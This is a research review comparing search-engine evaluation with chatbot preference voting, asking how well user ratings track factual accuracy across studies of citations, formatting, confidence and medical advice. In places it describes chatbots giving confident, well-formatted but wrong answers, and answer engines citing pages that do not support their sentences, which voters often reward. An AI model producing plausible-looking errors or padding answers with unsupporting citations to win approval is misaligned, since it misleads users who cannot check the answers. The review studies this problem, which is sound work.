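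The apparent improvement in spotting good sources also came partly from a drop in the control group. People with results from rank 300 picked out 14 percentage points more of the good sources they saw than they had before, while the control group picked out 24 points fewer. Smith and Kantor suggest that people with plenty of good results may have taken a few and stopped. If so, the groups ended up close together partly because people with the better engine did not make full use of it.

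People can only partly compensate for a worse search engine when time is short. In the experiment by Al-Maskari and colleagues, people typed more queries with the worse engine (4.09 per topic, versus 3.27) but still saved fewer relevant documents in the seven minutes they had. Scholer and Turpin did not let people reword their queries, which may have helped them detect the effect of one better result.

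Rewording a query can make a large difference. For *User Variability and IR System Evaluation*, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2015) wrote short everyday stories for 180 TREC topics, such as one about a resident whose city is starting a zero-waste policy and who wants to know which recycling projects have worked. They asked crowd workers what they would type into a search engine in each situation. One engine's scores varied across different people's queries for the same need at least as much as scores varied across engines given a single query. A batch evaluation with one query per topic leaves out this variation, so it misses much of what a persistent searcher can do about a bad list of results.

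### Disagreement about what is relevant

Scholer and Turpin sorted the people in their 2009 experiment by which documents they saved, to see how closely they agreed with the assessors about relevance. "Generous" users saved more than half of the documents they opened that the assessors had marked irrelevant. "Parsimonious" users saved fewer than half of the documents they opened that the assessors had put in the middle grade of relevance. Only 8 of the 37 people judged documents roughly as the assessors had.

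A relevant first result shortened the median time of the 19 generous users by 3.4 seconds, which was not significant. The reduction was about 16 seconds for parsimonious users and about 15 for TREC-like users, though the TREC-like group had only eight people and its result was not significant either (p = 0.077). Scholer and Turpin formed these groups afterwards, from the same searches whose times they compared, so the pattern needs confirmation from new data.

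The generous users also show why speed is an incomplete measure of success. Timing stopped when a person saved any document, so someone who quickly saved a page the assessors considered irrelevant got a better time than someone who kept looking for a relevant one.

But the assessors were not always right. Scholer describes another experiment in which 40 people judged documents that TREC had already graded. On one topic, nearly everyone rejected six of the ten documents in the middle grade. The researchers read the documents and found that at least five of the official judgments contradicted the topic's written instructions. Only 6 of those 40 people were generous, compared with 19 of 37 in the later experiment. This may be because the topics differed, but people may also lower their standards when they imagine a boss waiting for an answer.

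Allan and colleagues had similar trouble establishing the correct answers. Two annotators first agreed on what each question meant, but the number of answer parts they then identified still differed by 7.8 on average, when the average question had about 13 parts. Participants stopped searching when they thought they had finished, and even with nearly perfect lists they had found less than 60% of the official answer. Some of that shortfall probably comes from the overconfidence that Blair and Maron saw in their lawyers, and some may come from reasonable disagreement about what counts as a separate part.

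The choice of judge also affects the main result of Al-Maskari and colleagues. Their figures of 2.21 and 3.37 include only documents that both the searcher and the TREC assessors considered relevant. Since the same assessors' judgments determined which engine was better, this way of counting favours agreement with that ranking. Counting every document that people saved as relevant gives 3.96 with the worse engine and 5.31 with the better one. The advantage shrinks from 52% to 34% but remains significant across the 56 topics. It disappears in the groups of 14 topics.

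### Preferences between lists of results

Researchers can also show people two lists of search results and ask which is better, much as chatbot leaderboards do with answers. Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues did this with 296 crowd workers and 30 topics in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (2010). Each worker saw a query, a description of what the searcher wanted, and the first ten results from each of two systems, side by side. Workers could choose either list, call the two equally good, or say that neither was relevant. About one comparison in five was a trap that paired a relevant list with results for a different topic. Sanderson and colleagues threw out every answer from the 46 people who failed a trap.

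They compared the workers' choices with several batch scores, including normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). This score gives credit for each relevant document and reduces the credit further down the list. The version that Radlinski and Craswell used for a single query is

$$nDCG@k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{2^{rel_j}-1}{\log(j+1)}$$

*k* is the number of results scored, *rel_j* is the relevance grade of the result at rank *j*, with 0 for irrelevant, and *N* is the highest total possible from any ordering of the known relevant documents. A perfect ranking therefore scores 1. If a query has three equally relevant documents and the system puts them at ranks 2, 4 and 6, the ranking scores 0.67 over the first six results, compared with an average precision of 0.5.

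About eight workers judged each of 247 comparisons. The majority preferred the list with the higher nDCG in 65% of comparisons and the other list in 27%, and the workers were evenly split in 9%. These majority figures don't give the chance that a single worker would agree with nDCG.

Agreement depended heavily on how different the lists were. Sanderson and colleagues had chosen pairs of systems with the same number of relevant documents in the top ten for the topic as a whole. When one list had nothing relevant to the particular need in the description, the majority agreed with nDCG 72% of the time. When both lists had something relevant, agreement fell to 58%, with 34% disagreement. In those harder cases, counting the relevant documents in the top ten was barely better than chance at predicting which list people would choose.

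Sanderson and colleagues also sorted 1,307 comments in which the workers explained their choices. The most common reason, given in 332 comments, was that the results were on topic. Another 265 mentioned a particular site that the worker wanted to see, and only 16 concerned the quality or authority of the sources. The workers may have cared about trustworthiness without mentioning it, but there is little sign here that they were choosing the list more likely to give them true information.

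Sanderson and colleagues warn that a preference for one list does not show that people would be more satisfied with their search or complete their task better. The workers were imagining someone else's need, and nobody checked what they could have achieved with either list. People can notice small differences when they see both lists side by side, but those differences may be too small to affect the task or irrelevant to it.

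Interleaving observes people's choices during ordinary searches by merging two rankings into one list and counting which ranking's results they click. In the version that Radlinski and Craswell used, the rankings take turns adding their highest result that is not already on the list, and a coin toss decides which goes first in each round. The ranking that contributed more of the clicked documents wins that search, and ties are ignored. Users do not know that they are comparing rankings.

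Radlinski and Craswell collected up to 220,000 searches with clicks for each of their five pairs of formulas. Across the pairs, interleaving results correlated with differences in nDCG at 0.88 (p = 0.048) and with differences in MAP at 0.69, which was not significant. Five pairs are very few for estimating a correlation, and for one pair, users clicked slightly more on the results of the formula with the slightly lower nDCG.

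Interleaving needs many searches because most of them give little evidence about which ranking is better. In one comparison, both rankings put the same page first for the query "facebook", and 96% of searches ended with a click on it. Radlinski and Craswell estimated that 50,000 searches were about as reliable as 5,000 judged queries for detecting very small differences.

A click is also weaker evidence of success than a saved document, because people click in response to a page's title, summary and position on the list, before they have read it. Interleaving shows which results look more promising to users with real needs, but not whether the page answered their question or whether the answer was true.

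### Satisfaction with results

Huffman and Hochster (2007), in *How Well Does Result Relevance Predict Session Satisfaction?*, asked whether a simple relevance score could predict people's satisfaction at the end of a search session, which might involve several queries. Al-Maskari and colleagues report that seven people assessed the first three results for 200 queries from a Google log. Huffman and Hochster called the relationship between relevance and satisfaction "surprisingly strong". According to the blog post *Predicting satisfaction with search* (2008), their final measure used only the first query in each session and gave much more weight to the first result when the user was looking for a particular site.

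In *The Relationship between IR Effectiveness Measures and User Satisfaction*, Al-Maskari, Sanderson and Clough (2007) had 26 people search Google for information on subjects such as Mozart. The participants graded the relevance of the first ten pages from their best query and rated their satisfaction with the accuracy, coverage and ranking of the results. "Accuracy" here meant that the pages were relevant, not that their claims were true. The three satisfaction ratings had correlations of 0.60 to 0.79 with the total of the relevance grades and 0.53 to 0.70 with precision.

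For nDCG the correlations were only 0.10 to 0.26, largely because the researchers compared each list with the best possible ordering of the same ten pages. Ten slightly relevant pages and ten highly relevant ones therefore both scored a perfect 1, even though users could tell the two lists apart.

In this experiment the same people supplied both the relevance grades and the satisfaction ratings, so the strong correlations show, unsurprisingly, that people who liked the individual pages also liked the list. Nobody checked the ratings against an outside standard, so people who were satisfied with the coverage could have been as mistaken as Blair and Maron's lawyers.

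The larger experiment with 56 topics used the TREC assessors' judgments instead, and the link was much weaker. Average satisfaction was 2.34 with the better engine and 2.04 with the worse one, a significant difference. But across all the searches, the correlation between average precision and satisfaction was only 0.12. The topics with the largest gap between engines showed the smallest difference in satisfaction, 0.14 points, even though people saved 58% more relevant documents with the better engine.

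People's satisfaction was more closely related to the number of relevant documents they saved, but the correlation was 0.37, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 1977 survey of about 900 users of MEDLINE, a medical literature database, in which nearly 18% were dissatisfied with results that they said contained many relevant documents.

Part of the problem may be that relevance is only one of the things people want from a result. Jiang, He and Allan (2017), in *Comparing In Situ and Multidimensional Relevance Judgments*, collected judgments on several aspects of each result and found that together these consistently correlated better with people's experience of the search than relevance alone. Judging more aspects can therefore predict satisfaction better, but this doesn't show how well it predicts whether answers are correct.

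## How does judging a generated answer differ from judging a list of documents?

In the search experiments, assessors supplied the batch scores, and searchers gave their own opinions separately. With chatbots, a preference rating often serves both purposes. It is a user's opinion, like satisfaction, but developers use it as search researchers used average precision, to choose between systems and as a score to improve. Google, OpenAI and Meta regularly cite their Arena rankings when they release models, according to *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025).

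| | Search experiments | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| What the system returns | a ranked list of existing documents | a newly written answer |
| Score for choosing and improving systems | average precision and other batch scores | preference ratings, alongside benchmarks with known answers |
| The user's own verdict | satisfaction | preference ratings |
| Result against an outside standard | instances found, questions answered | whether the user ends up with a correct answer |

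Preference ratings fill two of these rows, so the result of Hersh and colleagues, which concerned assessors' judgments, does not transfer directly to them. Users' approval also can't serve as an independent check on a leaderboard, because the leaderboard already consists of it.

Evaluators use ratings this way partly because stored judgments work badly for generated text. A judgment of a newspaper article stays valid because the article never changes, but a chatbot may write something new every time. Gienapp, Scells and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*, point out that batch evaluations usually count a document as irrelevant if nobody has judged it, which doesn't help when nearly every answer is new. Stored reference answers still work for short facts. For anything longer, someone or something has to judge each new text, and asking people which of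 two answers they prefer is a simple way to do that.

### Selecting, reading and merging sources

Gienapp and colleagues divide a search into four steps: writing a query, selecting sources, reading them, and combining what they contain. A ranked list mainly helps with selecting and reading. A system that writes an answer does everything after the query. This saves a lot of work, but it can also remove some checking that searchers did incidentally. Someone who opened two newspaper articles on Cuban sugar would notice if they gave different export figures. A generated answer can give only one of the figures, though a good answer would mention the disagreement.

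A searcher can also skip a bad document quickly, as Scholer and Turpin's timings showed. A false sentence in the middle of an answer has no title or web address of its own that could make the reader distrust it, and the true sentences around it may make it more believable. A search engine can rank a misleading page first but doesn't alter the page, whereas a system that generates answers can introduce errors itself, either by changing what a source contained or by adding something that no source contained.

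People who select and read documents themselves do not always get better answers than an automatic system gives. In *Human Question Answering Performance using an Interactive Information Retrieval System*, Smucker, Allan and Dachev compared people with automatic systems on 30 complex questions from a 2007 TREC exercise. Eight NIST assessors used a ranked-list search engine to find and save answers, and did about as well as the average question-answering system. After ten minutes per question, five of the eight had beaten that average. The assessors judged their own answers, which may have favoured them, and the automatic systems of 2007 were far weaker than current chatbots. The assessors' results also varied widely. This variation probably matters more today than the average, because it means that some people lose more than others when a system does the selecting and reading for them.

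*User Simulations for Evaluating Answers to Question Series* (Lin, 2007) describes a 2003 experiment in which Lin and colleagues had people answer groups of related questions using a system that gave either the bare answer or the answer inside its sentence, paragraph or whole document. The amount of context made no significant difference to accuracy or time. People with more context typed far fewer questions because they came across other answers while reading. Overall, participants preferred paragraphs, which was sensible, but their preference didn't indicate which version produced more correct answers.

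### What a reader can see in an answer

Someone who reads an article can usually tell whether it is about Cuban sugar exports, but whether its figures are right depends on facts outside the article. This difference is not absolute, since searchers and assessors often disagreed about relevance, and some errors are obvious, such as a column of numbers with the wrong total. But people tend to ask about things they don't already know, which makes it hard for them to judge whether the answer is true.

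Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, tested this by deliberately including errors in some answers. They wrote four answers to each of ten questions: correct with a valid source, correct with no source, wrong with an invalid source, and wrong with no source. One question was where to combine mountain hiking with Malbec wine. The correct answer was Mendoza in Argentina. The wrong answer was Penedès in Spain, which does not produce Malbec, with a link to a real page about wine tours there. Ninety-six crowd workers each rated ten answers, one per question, and could open the sources.

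Neither the errors (p = 0.306) nor the sources (p = 0.394) had a significant effect on satisfaction. Workers did rate the wrong answers differently for factual correctness (p = 0.014), but the effect was below the study's threshold for a small effect, and Łajewska and colleagues treat it as no effect in their discussion. Satisfaction nevertheless correlated with how correct the workers thought an answer was (0.63). They apparently cared about accuracy but could seldom tell when an answer was wrong. The study used only ten questions, and the effect of the errors varied between them, so people may have caught some errors and missed others. They were better at noticing faults that were visible in the answer itself. In a companion study, 27 workers noticed when an answer to a contentious question covered only one side, and were less satisfied with it.

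A search engine ranks pages that other people wrote, and a page's style can be an imperfect clue to its reliability. A chatbot writes its own answer, so it can present a claim from a careless forum post in the same style as one from a medical guideline. Search engineers can't raise average precision by rewriting the documents, but chatbot developers can raise preference ratings by improving either the claims or the prose, because the ratings cover the whole answer.

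The timing of the rating matters too. Searchers in the Hersh and Turpin experiments gave their opinions after doing the task, while a chatbot voter usually judges an answer after reading it, before cooking the recipe or sending the letter. Users discover some errors when they use the answer, such as a program that will not run, and would take them into account in a later rating. Waiting would not help with every error, since a user may never notice a wrong date in a school essay.

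### Which errors can users compensate for?

People with a poor list of search results often reworded their query or read further down, which probably hid part of the difference between engines. The differences described above suggest that chatbot users can make up for a poor chatbot in the same way only when they detect its errors. This is an inference from how the two tasks work, and the search experiments did not test it.

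A simple calculation shows what would follow. Suppose that a chatbot gives a wrong answer to a share *e* of questions, and that users detect and correct a share *d* of those errors. They are then left with a wrong answer to

$$e(1-d)$$

of their questions. Let chatbot A be wrong 10% of the time and chatbot B 20%. If users catch nine errors in ten, they end up wrong 1% of the time with A and 2% with B, so their effort has removed most of the difference. If they catch only one in ten, they end up wrong 9% and 18% of the time.

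Voters can penalise only the errors they detect. Suppose chatbot A gets 10% of its answers wrong and chatbot B 20%. If users catch nine errors in ten, they see mistakes in 9% of A's answers and 18% of B's, which gives them a good reason to prefer A. If they catch only one in ten, they see mistakes in 1% and 2% and miss them in 9% and 18%, so the votes will hardly reflect the difference in accuracy. Preference ratings would therefore be least informative about accuracy where the choice of chatbot affects the user's result most. This is the reverse of the search experiments, where a large difference in scores sometimes made little difference to people.

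Readers may even reward an error they don't detect. Asked about hiking and Malbec, one chatbot might offer a single suggestion and say that it found little, while another gives a detailed but mistaken itinerary in Penedès. A voter who knows nothing about Spanish wine has good reason to choose the itinerary. How often this happens would have to be measured, and it depends on whether false answers tend to look more complete or more certain than true ones.

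Chatbot users can also compensate for a wrong answer by asking again, opening the sources, or looking the answer up elsewhere, although the same chatbot may repeat its error when asked again. Leaderboard voters automatically see two answers, and if these contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. This should make voters better at catching errors than someone reading a single answer, though they will see no contradiction if both chatbots make the same mistake.

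These methods work when people use them, and a careful reader could catch most of the errors in a short answer, but it is hard to know when to check. A searcher who sees ten irrelevant titles knows that the search has failed, whereas a plausible wrong answer looks like a success. Checking every answer would avoid this problem but take up much of the time that the chatbot was supposed to save. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes reading cited sources as laborious and notes that a link alone gives little idea of the evidence behind it. In a laboratory study of the paper's design, which shows supporting and contradicting excerpts next to the answer, readers took away more from the sources than with ordinary citations. The effort of checking therefore depends partly on the interface, as it did with search engines.

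### Answer engines with citations

Answer engines, which search the web and write an answer with links to their sources, fall between a ranked list and a plain chatbot. The system still selects and merges the material, but the reader can open the pages. If citations let people make up for not selecting and combining the sources themselves, they should rate answers higher when the citations support the claims.

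*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports the first large audit of these engines, with 1,450 queries run through four of them in early 2023. The 34 annotators first rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed, on a scale of 1 to 5, and then checked its citations. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

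| Engine | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

YouChat backed up only one sentence in nine with citations, yet annotators found it the most useful. Across the four engines, usefulness had a correlation of −0.96 with the share of citations that supported their sentences. The same figures give a correlation of only about −0.5 between usefulness and the share of sentences that were supported. Both correlations are based on just four averages, and the usefulness scores differ by less than 0.3 points. Comparing averages across engines also can't show whether people preferred the worse-supported answer to any particular question.

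Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation. Engines that copied closely from web pages had accurate citations, but the copied text did not always address the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied material about biological evolution. Annotators were right to find that less useful. The study also measured verifiability, which differs from correctness because a cited page can be false or can fail to support a true sentence.

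For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models through a section of the Arena site for chatbots with web search. They added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each feature a coefficient for how strongly it is associated with winning. People tended to choose longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209).

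For about 800 of the conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported its claim. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. An answer with a one-unit lead in either kind, on the scale of the analysis, would win about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal answer. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

Voters in this sample therefore gave irrelevant citations about as much credit as supporting ones. An irrelevant citation can accompany a true claim, so these voters did not necessarily choose false answers. The results are also correlations, and an answer with many citations may cover more of the topic. Miroyan and colleagues left the link between citations, coverage and factual accuracy to later work.

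Votes follow content to some extent. For 5,103 Search Arena comparisons, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used a language model to list the facts a good answer should contain, then scored each answer by how many it included. When voters had picked a winner, the scores favored the same answer about 54% of the time. Ties were also possible, so chance agreement would be nearer a third. But the model drew its list from the cited pages and the competing answers, so a false claim in an answer could have been listed as a fact and raised that answer's score.

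Miroyan and colleagues also compared a model with and without web search on the ordinary Arena, where they hid the citations. Voters had no overall preference, but they favoured the version with search when looking up facts (p = 0.012). Visible citations cannot explain that result. The search-based answers may have been more accurate, or the precise dates and figures typical of such answers may have made them look more accurate.

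Experiments that assign citations at random give stronger evidence of how citations affect a reader's impression, though they measure trust instead of preference. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI search to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Reference links increased trust about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask their own questions and found that even random citations, taken from other participants' questions, increased trust, though less than valid ones did. The address alone could show that a random link was irrelevant, but people checked the citations on only about one answer in ten.

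Results on scientific questions are more mixed. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that answers with more citations consistently scored higher in votes on its own platform, even when they discussed each reference only briefly. It attributes this to a bias towards answers that look comprehensive. By contrast, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers had voted on pairs of answers written from the same retrieved papers. An answer with a one-standard-deviation lead in number of citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while an answer with the same lead in diversity of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win.

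The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from the variety of sources, so their negative result applies mainly to citing the same papers repeatedly. Citing additional papers increases both the number and the variety, and the two effects partly cancel out. The voters were also researchers, who may be less impressed by a large number of references than the general public.

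The study's second dataset, ResearchQA, had only 169 usable comparisons, but it allowed Hou and colleagues to count citations that did not match the answer's reference list. An answer with one standard deviation more of these mismatches than its rival was 10.1 percentage points less likely to win. Experts evidently do penalise some citation errors, though readers can spot this kind without opening a source, by comparing the numbers in the text with the list. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the experts also penalised citations to real papers that failed to support the claim.

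## How often do people prefer the correct chatbot answer?

To measure how often people prefer the correct answer, researchers need pairs of answers and must know which one in each pair is correct. Leaderboard votes rarely include that information, so the direct evidence comes from small studies in which researchers planted errors or had experts check the answers. In the clearest of these, non-experts who expressed a preference chose the more accurate answer about three times out of four. Lay people often rated poor medical advice nearly as highly as good advice.

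### Pairs with planted errors

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a small OpenAI model answer each of 100 factual questions twice, in about five or eight sentences. They then put one to three errors, such as wrong names, numbers or dates, into one answer of each pair. They tried to keep the style unchanged, and corrected any obvious mistakes in the other answer. In the less accurate answer to a question about the architectural inspiration for the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the tower had nine storeys instead of eight, and sabotage was a possible cause of the lean.

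Three non-expert raters compared the answers. On average, they called 18% of the pairs a tie and chose the more accurate answer in 76.8% of the rest. They therefore picked the more accurate answer in about 63% of all judgments and the less accurate one in about 19%.

These raters did much better than the crowd workers in the study by Łajewska and colleagues, whose satisfaction barely depended on whether an answer was wrong. The setting probably helped, because these raters could compare two answers from the same model with similar content, whereas the crowd workers rated one answer at a time. On a leaderboard, two chatbots' answers usually also differ in length, layout and emphasis, which gives voters other reasons to prefer one.

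*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has a similar result from a different task. Raters read two conversations about the same question and the relevant background material, then judged which final answer was better. They had a preference in 57 of 96 comparisons, and in 41 of those 57 (72%) they chose the answer that a language model had scored as more correct. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from 59% to 82%. The language model's scores may also contain errors, which would make the raters look less accurate than they were.

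### How much does a factual error cost an answer?

A rater can notice an error and still prefer the answer for other reasons. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used a regression to estimate how much each of ten types of error lowers a text's overall rating when the others stay the same. They collected 900 texts, some from four language models and some from people, for three tasks: summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and giving how-to instructions. One group of crowd workers rated the quality of each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of the ten types of error each text contained.

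Six of the ten types of fault lowered the score, and refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less. The four types with no effect appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts.

So the raters cared about accuracy to some extent. The regression can't separate errors that people noticed and forgave from errors they missed, and the workers who marked the errors could miss them too. The workers' agreement with one another was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Catching a factual error, such as a wrong date, takes more knowledge or effort than noticing that a chatbot has refused to answer.

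Overall impressions also seem to have influenced the errors that workers marked. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. These texts were irrelevant but no more likely than usual to contain false statements, yet workers marked them as factually wrong more often.

The models in that study are now very old. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) studied what predicts preferences in a much larger collection of 1.3 million comparisons between long answers to about 300,000 questions. They used automatic tools to score the answers in a sample of 5,074 comparisons on nine qualities, then fitted a formula that predicts the preferred answer from the differences in scores. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). Conciseness had a weight of 0.17 and factuality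 only 0.05.

This agrees with the earlier finding that factual accuracy has a small influence on preference, but the exact weights are unreliable. Language models scored relevance, coherence and completeness, and these scores probably overlap too much for the formula to separate their effects. That would explain why relevance had a weight of −0.31, which taken literally means that people dislike relevant answers. Mistakes by the automatic fact-checker would also push the weight for factuality towards zero. About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where readers were mostly not judging chatbots, and a "preference" meant that a later comment had ended up with a higher score than an earlier one.

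The formula predicted 68% of the preferences in comparisons it had not seen, about as many as the best language model that Jahan and colleagues tried (69%). Nearly a third of the choices therefore depended on factors outside the formula, or on chance.

### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether people overlook errors in answers that sound confident. They gave the language models hidden instructions to write authoritatively or cautiously, and in other cases to use complex or simple language. Crowd workers again marked the errors. The researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

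The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The workers found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing and do not describe their own marks as strictly unbiased. But they varied the tone deliberately, which gives better evidence of its effect than a correlation would.

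Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. This figure is harder to interpret because good answers may sound more assured.

Later studies suggest that people do not always prefer the more confident answer. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, analysed 27,734 comparisons from three collections of human preferences, including Arena votes. People were somewhat more likely to choose answers that embraced flexibility or uncertainty than answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes. But Wedgwood and colleagues had removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, because they assumed correctness would mostly decide those votes. People who welcome uncertainty in career advice may still distrust a chatbot that hedges about a date, so the finding may not extend to factual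 questions.

In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), readers consistently preferred language models' explanations to people's, even though the models' texts scored lower on experts' criteria for health communication, which included how a text expresses certainty. The study attributes the preference to clear structure and a neutral tone, which may have made the explanations seem complete. It compared communication styles, so it doesn't show that readers chose the less accurate text.

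### Medical answers judged by lay people and experts

Lay raters usually can't check medical advice, and an error can hurt them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a health website and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers sorted these into high- and low-accuracy groups. In one experiment, 96 lay people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them.

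| Lay people's ratings | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Lay people rated the high-accuracy AI answers highest on average on every measure, so their ratings followed accuracy a little. But they judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, and rated them about as highly as the doctors' answers. Length doesn't explain the similar ratings, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. Presentation may have contributed, because some of the doctors' answers were hurried and full of typing errors.

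The lay readers' mistake may be smaller than it looks. An answer went into the low-accuracy group if most of the physicians answered "maybe" or "no" when asked whether it was accurate, so the group includes doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, their accuracy ratings for the two did not differ significantly.

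Later studies have also found that lay people have trouble telling medical answers apart. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people rated answers from several commercial chatbots favourably, with little difference between the chatbots. The study also compared their ratings with those of five physicians, question by question. For Gemini, lay people put more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate. For ChatGPT, lay people found the answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete harder to understand. Fifteen raters are too few to establish either pattern, but the ChatGPT result is a plausible example of a better answer losing votes because it is harder to read.

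*But it sounded confident*, a study of how accuracy, tone and disclaimers affect users' medical decisions, found that users agreed fairly strongly with accurate advice. Their reactions to inaccurate advice ranged from strong scepticism to notable agreement, depending on the scenario. An average detection rate can therefore hide large differences in how often people catch particular errors.

Experts and lay people sometimes disagree about which answer is more accurate. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, compared GPT-3.5's answers to 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease with answers from a book by specialists. Three physicians and three patients chose between them without knowing the source, and overall they preferred ChatGPT's answer in 48.4% of comparisons. Both groups thought ChatGPT's answers were more complete. The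 physicians rated the specialists' answers as more accurate (p = 0.02, which may not be significant after correcting for the number of tests), while the patients slightly favored ChatGPT's answers on accuracy.

The accuracy scores in that study are opinions, so they show a disagreement but not who was right, though the physicians were better placed to judge. For ChatGPT's answers, overall quality ratings correlated at 0.84 with both accuracy and empathy ratings. The raters may have formed one general impression of each answer and based all their scores on it, much as the crowd workers seem to have done with irrelevant texts.

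Less expert raters can also prefer the same answers as experts. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's advice about medicines, using a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator. Each preferred the physicians' answer in at least 97% of 70 comparisons. They agreed much less about which answers contained false information. The beginner found errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%.

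So the beginner could pick the better answer without finding all the errors. This works when the more accurate answers also tend to be better in a way that is easier to see. Here, both the beginner and the expert thought the physicians' answers were also better written.

Patients don't always favour chatbots either. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a patient panel compared answers to messages from people with cancer. The panel trusted the chatbot and the physicians about equally on general patient education, but on medical decisions rated 49% of the chatbot's answers as slightly trustworthy or worse, compared with 7% of the physicians'.

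Across these studies, raters seem to do best when two similar answers disagree about a checkable detail, and worst when they judge a single piece of specialist advice. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used different people, answers and scales. An experiment that gave the same raters both easy and hard questions would test it properly.

### What predicts a vote

Most leaderboard votes come with no verified answer, but researchers can still measure how the winning answers are presented. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot comparison site run by the French government. In each vote, a person compared two of 116 models in French and picked a winner. The researchers reconstructed the text visible at the time of each vote, then added differences in presentation to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as Miroyan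 and colleagues did with citations.

The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when it leads by one standard deviation in a feature. The last column converts the fuller estimate into the share of votes that answer would get against an otherwise equal one.

| Feature | Formatting features only | With length and language added | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% | 52.6% |
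| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Length | | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | +16.8% | 53.9% |

No single feature decides many votes. The estimates for formatting shrink when the formula includes length and language, because long answers tend to have more bold text and lists. Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words, and it is almost unrelated to answer length. It may partly reflect specific, technical content, so it could be wrong to call it a matter of style.

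The association with bold text was strongest for questions about politics and government (+64%) and law (+44%), and weakest for education (+15%), though the estimates for smaller subjects are imprecise. In the fuller analysis, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% when they voted after several. People may rely less on layout once they have read more, but those who continue a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

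Preferring a longer answer can be reasonable, because it may contain more correct information. Suppose someone asks what to avoid while taking a certain medicine. One answer gives two true warnings, and another gives those two and four more. If the extra warnings are all true, the longer answer is better. If one of them is false, the longer answer still contains more correct information, but also an error, and which answer is better depends on how much harm the false warning could do. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that raters often judged AI answers to medical questions more complete and helpful than physicians' answers, and that the AI answers tended to be longer.

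The French votes also suggest that people want enough information more than they want length itself. A one-standard-deviation lead in length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% higher odds among answers that were already long. Wedgwood and colleagues found that readers of a forum about academic life generally preferred shorter and less formal comments.

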